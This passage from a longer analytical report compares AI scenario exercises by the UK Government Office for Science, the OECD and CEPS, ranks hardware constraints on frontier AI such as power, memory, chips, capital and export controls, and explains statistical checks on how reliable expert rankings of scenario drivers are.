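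Transformation Economy's change from 3 to 5 for adoption looks more like a correction. The office reasons that AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it, which was just as true in 2023. A 5 may also have been awkward to give on the old axis, because its high end combined widespread use with companies and governments consulting the public and so winning its approval, while AI Disrupts the Workforce was about a strong public backlash. The high end of the new axis covers only how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it, so the scenario can combine maximum adoption with mass protests.

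### What the new set lost and gained

Dropping Unpredictable Advanced AI removed the only scenario in which highly capable AI was open to everyone. In the 2026 set, the one scenario with top capability scores 2 for access, because the leading developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. That could happen, but the Government Office for Science also reports that open-weight models currently match closed ones after about three months, so it seems at least as plausible that they would continue to follow closely. The set has no scenario for a government that wants to know how its rules would work if anyone could download a model that outperforms experts.

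The dropped scenario was also the only one that combined very high capability with little use. The office acknowledges that this could happen, for instance if legal or cultural barriers hold back adoption, but its three scenarios with capability of 3 or more all have adoption of 4 or more.

The new set improved the treatment of cooperation. In 2023, GO-Science called geopolitics a critical uncertainty but gave no scenario more than 3 for cooperation. The office had decided to avoid any scenario that was largely benign, because most of its experts thought that good outcomes would require new policies. An official designing the UK's part in an international inspection scheme would therefore have had no cooperative world to test it in. Augmented Growth, which the office added for the sake of balance, scores 5. (The office has also made a 5 easier to reach. In 2023, the high end meant that countries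 shared resources and fought less. In 2026, it means that they agree on standards while they continue to compete and build military AI.)

So the same drivers can produce sets of scenarios with very different gaps. Even a team that has ranked its drivers correctly and is keeping them should check which combinations its new scenarios leave out.

### Did the drivers survive because they were right?

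The Government Office for Science kept its drivers through three years in which AI changed a great deal, which might mean that the 2023 experts identified what matters. The peer reviewers could have objected to the whole list but seem to have asked only for small changes. The office thanks 16 outside experts for reviewing or advising on the new edition, including people from Google DeepMind, IBM and several universities.

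But these drivers are so broad that it is hard to imagine an event between 2023 and 2026 that would have persuaded anyone that capability, access, safety, use or geopolitics had stopped mattering to the future of AI. Compute and misuse both moved from one driver to another without changing the list of drivers.

Most of the real change was in the list of smaller uncertainties. The 2023 list included bias, which shared a heading with alignment, and the professional skills of the UK workforce. Neither has a heading in the 2026 list, which adds headings for continual learning (whether a system keeps learning after its release) and algorithmic efficiency. Someone therefore decided that some uncertainties mattered more than before and others less. Readers would most like to see these judgements scored, but the office published them only as a change in headings.

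The office also reviewed its own list, so people probably started from the existing drivers and looked for faults. A stronger test would be to ask a new panel to list and score drivers without seeing the old list. If the panel came up with much the same six, that would be good evidence for them. It might also come up with drivers that the office's review probably could not have found, such as the electricity supply or the finances of AI companies.

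### How capability came first

Neither edition officially ranks the drivers, but the 2026 edition puts capability first in practice. The office sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and the other drivers produce different futures within each trajectory. The 2023 edition had no such grouping and treated capability as just one of five drivers.

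This makes sense for a set that every department is supposed to use, because what AI can do affects jobs, security and public services. It is less convincing for a question about governance. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation and Transformation Economy scores 1. Someone who knew only that AI progress would continue at its present pace could not say which to expect. A team asking how tightly frontier AI will be governed would probably do better to sort the scenarios by cooperation and then see how capability varies within each group.

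The Department of Health and Social Care went further and stopped treating capability as a driver. In a case study published by the Government Office for Science, the department assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would deploy it, govern it and get value from it. It kept the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two in which progress slows. It also redefined the remaining drivers. For example, global cooperation came to include whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad.

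The department was asking a narrower question, so it held constant the driver that organises the whole set. That is reasonable for finding out how a health service would cope with powerful AI, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how many doctors to train, because the plan would never be tested against a future in which AI progressed more slowly than expected.

### The driver that the UK left out on purpose

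Both editions exclude action by the UK government, so UK regulation can't rank as a driver, however much it matters. Action by other governments can rank, and it often appears in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for instance, a partnership between the US government and American companies decides who gets the best models.

Excluding one driver also makes the drivers that work through it seem less influential than they are. The Government Office for Science admits that public trust could turn out to be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads to significant government intervention, but its scenarios exclude such intervention. This is like deleting the row and column for regulation from a cross-impact matrix, which would remove every chain that runs from trust through regulation to adoption.

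Labour displacement has the same problem. In Transformation Economy, unemployment rises to recession levels, there are large protests, and AI becomes the decisive political issue in the UK, yet the government does nothing about it. The office describes how capability, security and adoption increase displacement, so in the scenarios displacement is mostly a result of other drivers. In reality, it might be one of the main causes of new AI laws.

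A team using the set for a question about British regulation should put trust and displacement on its list and score their effect on the law separately. A company that sells AI in the UK could also add regulation itself.

### The OECD: four speeds of progress

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends. They also list driver mapping among their methods, but their account of the methods contains no scores for drivers. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

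They do publish scores for what AI can do in each scenario, on nine scales from 1 to 5 that cover abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each scenario also has two variants, some with uneven progress. In one variant of the scenario where progress continues, AI remains forgetful. In another, it works only in digital environments. A single capability score, like the UK's, hides these differences, which could matter to a regulator because AI that can't act in the physical world probably needs different rules from AI that can.

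In their OECD study, Hobbs and colleagues ask how far AI will progress by 2030. Capability is the outcome they examine, so the study should not be counted as ranking it first among the drivers. For a team that studies governance, the whole study describes a single axis in detail. Its drivers are the factors that determine how fast AI progresses, and the first uncertainty it discusses is whether larger models will continue to perform better. Since 2010, the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year, and the amount of training data has grown 2.6 times a year. Performance has risen predictably with scale, a pattern known as scaling laws. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these are trends in past data and may not continue. Some experts think that today's models mostly memorise and interpolate, and so could reach a ceiling, but others dispute this.

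The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress, and they agreed that nobody could yet rule out any of the four scenarios. Their views are good evidence that capability belongs among the critical uncertainties. They support a high score for uncertainty better than anything GO-Science has published, but they are not evidence about how important capability is.

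The two organisations' slowest scenarios differ. The OECD paper, which uses information up to October 2025, includes a future in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in October 2025. The Government Office for Science, writing eight months later, has no such scenario, and even in its slowest one AI is much more capable than in 2026. Progress might still stall, but at a higher level of capability than in the OECD scenario.

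### CEPS: the staff chose and the experts joined up

The Brussels think tank CEPS looked further ahead, to 2045. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, report on a two-day workshop about how AI could change innovation and work in Europe. It had four axes, which CEPS researchers had chosen beforehand by desk research:

- whether countries coordinate the governance of AI or go their own ways
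- whether markets or governments drive research and development
- whether AI capabilities grow exponentially or level off
- whether AI mostly automates work or helps people to do it

The first two axes gave four scenarios about the wider world, and the other two gave four about the workplace. The researchers then invited experts with backgrounds relevant to these four drivers, and fifteen outside experts and six from CEPS took part. They could enrich the scenarios and criticise their logic, but they didn't rank the drivers. Since CEPS had picked them for their knowledge of these four, they were unlikely to say that a fifth mattered more. Even so, after the axes were fixed, the experts who worked on the workplace scenarios considered demographics pivotal in all four, because a shrinking workforce would make labour more valuable.

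The experts voted on which scenarios about the wider world went with which scenarios about the workplace. They overwhelmingly linked government-led research to slower progress that helps workers, and market-led research to exponential progress and automation. They reasoned that private companies compete on speed and cost, while governments try to avoid social disruption. Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that the two workplace axes "effectively collapsed" onto the research axis, but they don't report the vote counts.

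This is the problem of correlated axes that can spoil a 2x2, and the researchers did well to look for it. Four independent axes allow 16 combinations, but if three of them always move together, only four remain. CEPS developed two of these. To avoid caricatures, the team paired coordinated governance with rapid automation, and fragmented governance with slower progress. The more obvious pairing would have produced one very good future and one very bad one. The team chose its pairing after the experts had voted, so it is not evidence that they considered coordination likely in a world of rapid automation.

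A minority of the experts thought that governments could also achieve exponential progress if they pooled their resources, and Aires Gomes and colleagues add that progress might stop however much freedom and money companies have. In either case, the three axes would no longer move together, and the exercise has no scenario for that.

### Who ranked what

| | Who chose the drivers | How | What came first | Published scores for importance and uncertainty? |
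| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GO-Science, 2023 | The office, with input from experts | Research, workshops and clustering | No order among the five | None in the account of the method |
| GO-Science, 2026 | The office, after peer review | Review of the 2023 list | Capability, which groups the scenarios | No fresh vote reported |
| OECD, 2026 | OECD staff, with input from experts | Literature, interviews, driver mapping and trends | Pace of capability progress, which is also the question | None in the account of the method |
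| CEPS, 2025 | CEPS staff | Desk research | Who drives research, which emerged when experts linked the scenarios | None in the account of the method |

Every row includes capability or its pace in some form, but the rows aren't independent. The 2026 UK edition cites the OECD paper, and the Government Office for Science names the paper's lead author, Hamish Hobbs, among the outside experts who helped. The UK's description of its middle trajectory also closely resembles the OECD's. In both, AI works on tasks that would take a person about a month, within limits that people set. The UK edition and the OECD paper should therefore count as little more than one opinion about how to divide up the future of AI.

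CEPS and GO-Science also disagree about what causes what. In the CEPS exercise, whoever pays for research largely determines how fast capabilities grow. GO-Science includes the role of governments in AI development in its driver about access, and expects fast progress to concentrate control in the few companies that can afford the data and compute. A ministry that followed CEPS would therefore watch research budgets first, while one that followed GO-Science would watch capabilities first.

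The dates may explain some of this. A change in who funds research has much more time to affect what AI can do over twenty years than over the four years to 2030, when capabilities may depend more on chips and data centres that companies have already ordered. A team can't settle this from the published exercises, because none of them shows how strongly its experts thought one driver affected another. The team would have to ask its own panel to score both links for the date in its own question.

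## Ranking hardware constraints on frontier AI

The UK scenarios treat compute as part of capability, and a panel could score it for importance and uncertainty like any other driver. A team can also calculate which part of compute is the bottleneck, because a data centre needs chips, memory, electricity and money in roughly known proportions, and analysts can estimate the supply of each.

### The binding constraint

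Suppose one unit of computing needs one unit each of power, memory, chips and capital. A developer has enough power for 8 units, memory for 9, chips for 10 and capital for 12. (All these numbers are invented.) Output is the smallest of the four:

output = min(8, 9, 10, 12) = 8

Power is the binding constraint, the one input whose shortage currently sets the limit on output. More memory, chips or capital would add nothing.

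| Situation | Power | Memory | Chips | Capital | Output | What binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 8 | Power |
| 20% more power | 9.6 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 9 | Memory |
| 20% more memory as well | 9.6 | 10.8 | 10 | 12 | 9.6 | Power |
| Start, but 30% fewer chips | 8 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 7 | Chips |

Raising power by 20% lifts output by only 12.5%, because memory then becomes the limit and 0.6 units of power go unused. Chips have no effect in the first three rows, but losing 30% of them cuts the developer's output by an eighth. A planner therefore needs to know which input limits output today and how far each input could plausibly rise or fall by the date in the focal question.

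The model can also account for uncertainty. Suppose power will certainly be enough for 8 units, but memory is equally likely to be enough for 6 or 12. Output will be either 6 or 8, depending entirely on memory, so memory would make the better axis. A team that looked only at averages would conclude that power is the binding constraint, because the average for memory is 9. With more inputs, the team can ask panellists for a range for each, have a computer draw thousands of random combinations, and count how often each input is lowest.

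Growth rates are a poor substitute for this calculation because they leave out how much of each input is available now. A Stanford course page lists annual growth of 45% for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity, and it names energy, the slowest, as the bottleneck. But if there is enough power for 12 units and enough chips for 8, a year of growth at those rates raises power to 13.8 and chips to 11.6, so chips are still the bottleneck. Power becomes the bottleneck only in the second year, when there is enough power for 15.9 units and enough chips for 16.8.

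### Efficiency and substitution

The model assumes fixed proportions, which rarely last. If new chips need 20% less power per unit of computing, the power that supported 8 units can support 10 without any new power stations, and memory becomes the limiting constraint.

Over several years this effect can be very large. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), the research institute Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run 5,000 times larger than that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed about 27 megawatts. If power grew in proportion to the size of the run, the larger run would need 135 gigawatts (GW). But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6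 GW.

Efficiency still seems to be improving quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A developer can also replace a scarce input with a plentiful one. In the invented example, suppose gas turbines can supply one extra unit of power for two units of capital. Producing 9 units then takes 11 units of capital, which the developer has, so memory becomes the limit instead of power. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes how xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis and rented gas generators that arrive by road. Chips are so expensive that developers can afford such measures. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that paying for new gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware, and that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

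### Epoch AI's ranking of 2024

Epoch AI studied whether developers could keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold each year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow. The table shows these estimates as multiples of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (GPT-4 = 1) | Epoch AI's assessment |
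| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 1,000 to 100,000 | Likely to bind first |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000 to 250,000 | Next to bind |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million | The most uncertain |
| Latency (delays as chips exchange results) | 150,000 to 5 million | Distant |

Considered together, the limits allowed a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which was also the size that runs would reach by 2030 if the fourfold trend continued. So Epoch AI ranked the limits but didn't expect any of them to stop the trend before then.

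Other criteria would have produced a different order. Epoch AI thought that power might be easier to expand than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 GW before. A planner ranking the constraints by how hard they are to fix could therefore have put chips first. A planner choosing a scenario axis might have picked data, because it could have been either the second-tightest limit or no limit.

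The study also set aside, as a separate question, whether anyone would pay for such a run. It assumed the inputs were partly correlated. For example, companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest heavily in power too.

### What replaced it

Epoch AI's 2025 work did more than update the four-part ranking. In April it calculated that, on existing trends, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI expected companies to find the chips and the money but possibly not the power. Its September report, *AI in 2030*, again forecasts that growth will probably continue. The most credible reasons it gives for a change of trend include shortages of chips or energy, investor sentiment, tight regulation and the automation of AI research. By December,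 according to its *AI energy use*, Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

The question had also changed, from the size of a training run to total computing capacity. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for the text and code that models produce seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Two of the four limits from 2024, training data and latency, matter much less for total capacity, because they limit the size of a training run but not how many customers a developer can serve with a finished model.

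Chip supply consists of several constraints. A modern AI chip combines a processor (the "logic"), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC more than quadrupled its packaging capacity between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. This expansion moved the bottleneck to memory, as extra power does in the invented example. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

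Part of the evidence for this is Epoch AI's estimate that the four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM. However, manufacturers produce HBM and advanced packaging almost entirely for AI, so the designers' share would be high even if both were plentiful. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM suppliers are effectively sold out, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest of them.

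### Power, memory or money

Analysts disagreed throughout 2026 about what was limiting AI. In June, DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (2026) reported that the industry worried less about whether enough electricity existed than about whether it would arrive on time. Developers were therefore turning to on-site gas turbines and fuel cells. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also ranks power above chips. It says new data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for electricity, and that the largest cloud companies can't power all the chips they already own.

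On-site generation has limits too. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* mentions a gas turbine backlog of several years and problems with permits and labour. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that new US power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection and that transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete. These waits depend partly on regulators, so a political decision can loosen or tighten the constraint.

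The case for memory as a constraint comes largely from the companies that sell it. In July, SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply and that demand would exceed his company's capacity even beyond 2030 (CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026). In August he said that the shortage would end in late 2030 and that he saw no sign of oversupply (TMTPost, *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*). The company repeated the 2030 forecast in October (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

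Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements are better evidence of a shortage than the company's own forecast, because a memory maker benefits from telling customers to buy now. The customers who signed them evidently don't expect memory to be easy to find in those years, but the agreements are weak evidence about 2030. The bank UBS expects the wider memory market to be short until at least the second quarter of 2028, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026).

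Some people in the industry think money is the real limit. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck, and cites an estimate that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. It said this when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power and have to raise a lot of money to build it.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the debt that funds data centres for the AI developer Anthropic and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and outside investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. But most lenders wanted support from a richer company. The chip designer Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for computing equipment,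 and Google supports the loans for the buildings. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion for equipment without such support, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. This is good evidence that large suppliers can still support borrowing by AI developers, but weaker evidence that lenders would trust the developers alone.

Power and memory can both be binding constraints at the same time, because companies can be short of different things. Suppose one company has power for 5 units and chips for 8, and another has power for 8 and chips for 5. Together they have 13 of each, so the totals match, but each company can run only 5 units. Companies can fix some of this by trading. For instance, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Memphis data centre.

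The same analysis shows why a limit on the world's chip output may not yet limit the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. If the top two have 20% now and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the total does.

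### How limiting and how uncertain

The next table gives rough judgements, based on this evidence, for a question about 2030. Another reader could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Constraint | How limiting in late 2026 | How uncertain by 2030 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | High in places such as Northern Virginia | Medium | Grid waits are long, but developers can generate power on site |
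| Memory | High | Medium to high | Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years |
| Packaging | Medium | Low to medium | TSMC has already expanded it quickly |
| Advanced logic | Low to medium | Medium | AI can outbid other buyers, but its share of demand is growing |
| Capital | Low for the largest developers | High | Investors can change their minds faster than anyone can build a factory |

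How certain a memory chip shortage is depends on the year. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports that extra wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers make chips, take at least four to five years to secure. Major new plants from Samsung and Micron won't start production until 2028. A shortage in 2027 is therefore close to what Wack called a predetermined element, and a team should probably include it in every scenario. The shortage is much less certain to last until 2030, because the new plants will be running by then and demand could have risen or fallen.

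Capital seems to limit the largest developers least today, but the amount available in future could vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of total compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If investors lost confidence, orders for memory and electricity would fall, and both shortages might disappear within a year or two. Investment is therefore worth considering before memory or power as a hardware axis for 2030 scenarios, even though neither side in the dispute over power and memory would call it the binding constraint.

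Some constraints also take longer to relieve as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a usual construction time of one to two years for a data centre and one to three years for a very large one, although xAI built its first Memphis site in 122 days. A team writing scenarios for 2028 has fewer ways to relieve a constraint than one writing for 2035.

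### Export controls change the ranking for one country

Export controls are the most direct link between hardware and governance, because they let a government make an input scarce in one country while leaving it plentiful in another. Suppose Country A has the inputs from the invented example, while Country B has power for 12 units, capital for 9 and only 5 units of chips, all imported from A. If A bans the export of 2 of those units, B's output falls from 5 to 3. A's output stays at 8 even if it keeps the 2 units, because power is its limiting input. If chips had been the limiting input in A as well, keeping them would have raised A's output.

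China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December alone. New American controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Epoch AI attributes the jump in American designers' share of HBM both to the controls and to the designers' own growing demand. The controls freed memory for American companies, but demand from those companies was so high that memory remained their bottleneck.

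US rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China show how quickly policy can change. The US has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. Officials would review each application, exports couldn't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce the production capacity available to them, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the US. The chips also faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the US.

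By May, the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that no chips had arrived. The Chinese government wanted its companies to use domestic processors and was restricting imports. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

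The supply of H200s to a Chinese company was thus the smaller of the number Washington licensed and the number Beijing admitted, and for most of 2026 Beijing set the limit. A planner who followed only American policy would have expected the January rule to make chips much more plentiful in China. The waiting chips also used memory that could have gone into other chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288, so 600,000 H200s contain as much memory as about 294,000 B300s.

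On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason, and she did not say whether the halt was permanent.

A day earlier, the US had also announced restrictions on chip exports to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access. Renting chips abroad is a substitute for importing them, so this rule could matter more to Chinese developers than the end of H200 sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing promised countermeasures without specifying any. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62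 billion in revenue next year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers are already waiting for Nvidia's newest chips.

If Kress is right, export policy barely changes how many chips Nvidia sells but strongly affects who gets them. A team asking how fast American developers will progress could give it a modest score for importance, but a team asking about Chinese developers should score it high for both importance and uncertainty, since the supply of H200s has depended on two governments and a company, all of which changed course within a year. The ranking for China could change again by 2030 if Chinese chipmakers catch up. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to argue that keeping American companies out of China would help Chinese chipmakers, and Beijing seems to have reached a similar conclusion when it restricted the imports itself.

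## How much of a ranking is noise

A team that repeats its scoring exercise a month later with a different panel will probably get a somewhat different order, even if nothing relevant has changed. The order depends partly on who sits on the panel, how the questions are worded, how finely the team splits the drivers, which scale it uses, and how it combines the scores. Before a planner concludes that a driver has become more or less important, it helps to know how far these choices alone can move it in the ranking.

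### Ten experts and two drivers

Suppose ten experts score US–China cooperation and capability progress, the two leading drivers in the earlier invented example. The team multiplies each expert's importance score by their uncertainty score. These scores are also invented.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
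| Cooperation | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 18.5 |
| Capability progress | 16 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 17.3 |
| Difference | 9 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 1.2 |

Each driver's scores have a standard deviation of about 4. If the scores for the two drivers are independent, as they nearly are here, the standard error of the gap between the means is:

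√(4²/10 + 4²/10) ≈ 1.8

The gap of 1.2 is therefore two-thirds of a standard error. If experts in general rated the two drivers equally, about a quarter of ten-person panels would put cooperation ahead by 1.2 or more (a one-sided p of about 0.25), so this panel has not established which driver comes first. With the same gap and spread, a panel would need about 60 experts to bring p down to 0.05.

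The same people score both drivers, so the scores often aren't independent. Some experts give high scores to everything, which raises both averages without changing the gap between them. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall to 0.8 and the p-value to about 0.08. The team should work from the difference between each expert's two scores, as in the bottom row, rather than from the two averages.

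The standard error should also be based on scores from before any discussion. Experts' scores in a Delphi exercise tend to converge from round to round, so the standard deviation shrinks even though nobody new has joined the panel. A standard error from the final round will usually be too small.

### Dropping experts and resampling the panel

The simplest check is to recalculate the ranking ten times, leaving out a different expert each time. Cooperation stays ahead every time, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. This check is good at catching a ranking that depends on one person, as with the superforecasters' top question for 2030 in *Conditional Trees*, but a ranking that passes may still be fragile. In our ranking, four experts prefer cooperation, four prefer capability progress and two have no preference, and without experts 1 and 6, capability progress leads by 0.6 points.

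The bootstrap is a better test. It treats the panel as a small model of the wider population of experts:

1. Write each expert's complete set of scores on a card.
2. Draw ten cards, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some experts appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the ranking from these ten cards.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each driver comes first, or in the top two.

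For the panel above, capability progress ranks first in a little under a quarter of the resamples. With a dozen drivers, the count for the top two matters most, because those two drivers become the axes.

Advice on panel size rests on little evidence. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review, recommends 8 to 23 people and notes that in a panel of ten each person supplies a tenth of the answers. The upper figure comes from *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005), which used the bootstrap to expand the answers of 23 specialists in healthcare quality into larger simulated panels. The review itself calls this a single dated study. The specialists also had similar training, so the result may not apply to a panel that mixes chip analysts with lawyers.

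Resampling also can't add an opinion that nobody on the panel holds. If a think tank recruits ten people from its own circle, every resample will contain only people from that circle, and the ranking may look very stable. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a guide to surveys in critical-care research, warns of bias from choosing experts non-randomly, which is how nearly all panels are recruited.

The obvious way to check a ranking is to have a second panel score the same list. There seems to be no published experiment in which separate panels rank the same scenario drivers, so we don't know how much the rankings of two competent panels usually differ. The two human panels in *Scalable Delphi* disagreed, but they were estimating cyber risks, not ranking drivers. *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight* (Förster and von der Gracht, 2014) compared panels of company insiders with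 panels of outsiders, and a team could borrow that design. Splitting twenty experts at random into two panels would show how much the ranking depends on which experts happen to be on each panel. Recruiting one panel from AI companies and the other from regulators would show how much further the rankings differ when the experts' backgrounds do.

### Do the experts agree with one another?

If every expert ranks the drivers from 1 to n, Kendall's W measures how far the rankings agree. Add up the ranks each driver receives and call the total Rᵢ. With m experts, the average total is m(n + 1)/2. Then:

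S = Σ(Rᵢ − m(n + 1)/2)²

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all the totals are equal. To compare it with chance, calculate m(n − 1)W, which roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom if people rank at random. (Ties need a correction.)

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi on European AI governance. This version of the method maps disagreements instead of pushing people towards consensus. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other NGOs, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. A second round in May and June drew 19 answers, 12 of them from people who had taken part in the first. The second round asked new questions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have given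 the same answer twice.

In one first-round question, the experts ranked five aspects of AI governance, with 1 as the most important. These are policy priorities rather than driving forces, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Aspect | Total of ranks | Mean rank | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness | 59 | 2.81 | 1.75 |
| Access to computing power and data | 63 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
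| Safety of advanced models | 63 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Concentration of power | 64 | 3.05 | 1.47 |
| Citizen participation | 66 | 3.14 | 1.49 |

The totals add up to 315, so 21 people gave complete rankings and the average total is 63. S is 16 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 26, and W is 12 × 26 / (441 × 120), or about 0.006. The chi-squared value is 0.5 on four degrees of freedom. If 21 people ranked the five aspects at random, they would show at least this much agreement about 97% of the time.

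Ojanen and colleagues nevertheless put transparency first, and they suggest that experts prefer technical levers to citizen participation when they have to choose. The totals don't support either conclusion. If one expert who ranked transparency first and citizen participation last had swapped the two, the totals would have been 63 and 62, and the last-placed item would have overtaken the first.

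The spread of the answers is more informative than the order. Transparency and the safety of advanced models have almost the same mean rank (2.81 and 3.00), but the experts disagree much more about transparency. Its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) is 4, the largest possible on this scale, so roughly a quarter of the experts or more must have ranked it first and as many last. For safety the range is 0, so at least half of them ranked it third, the middle rank. Adding experts would make the averages more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement about transparency, so a planner should report both camps.

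The panel could separate items when it had clearer preferences. In the second round, 18 experts rated six ways to keep EU rules on AI up to date on a scale of 1 to 5. Enforcement resources averaged 4.44, while regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, averaged 3.39. That gap is more than three times its standard error, which is about 0.3 if the ratings are treated as independent. Three other options had total scores of 65, 65 and 64, which are too close to rank.

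A high W can also be misleading. Suppose ten experts rank ten drivers identically, except that half put driver B second and driver C third, and the other half reverse them. W is 0.994, although the panel is evenly split on which driver should become the second axis.

### Wording, splitting and scale

Ojanen and colleagues had to discard a question that asked how important each of five goals was, from 1 to 5. Some respondents thought they were being asked to rank the goals and used each number once, so a 3 meant "moderately important" from one person and "third from the bottom" from another. The researchers dropped ranking questions from the second round because experts had found them difficult and thought many options deserved the same rank.

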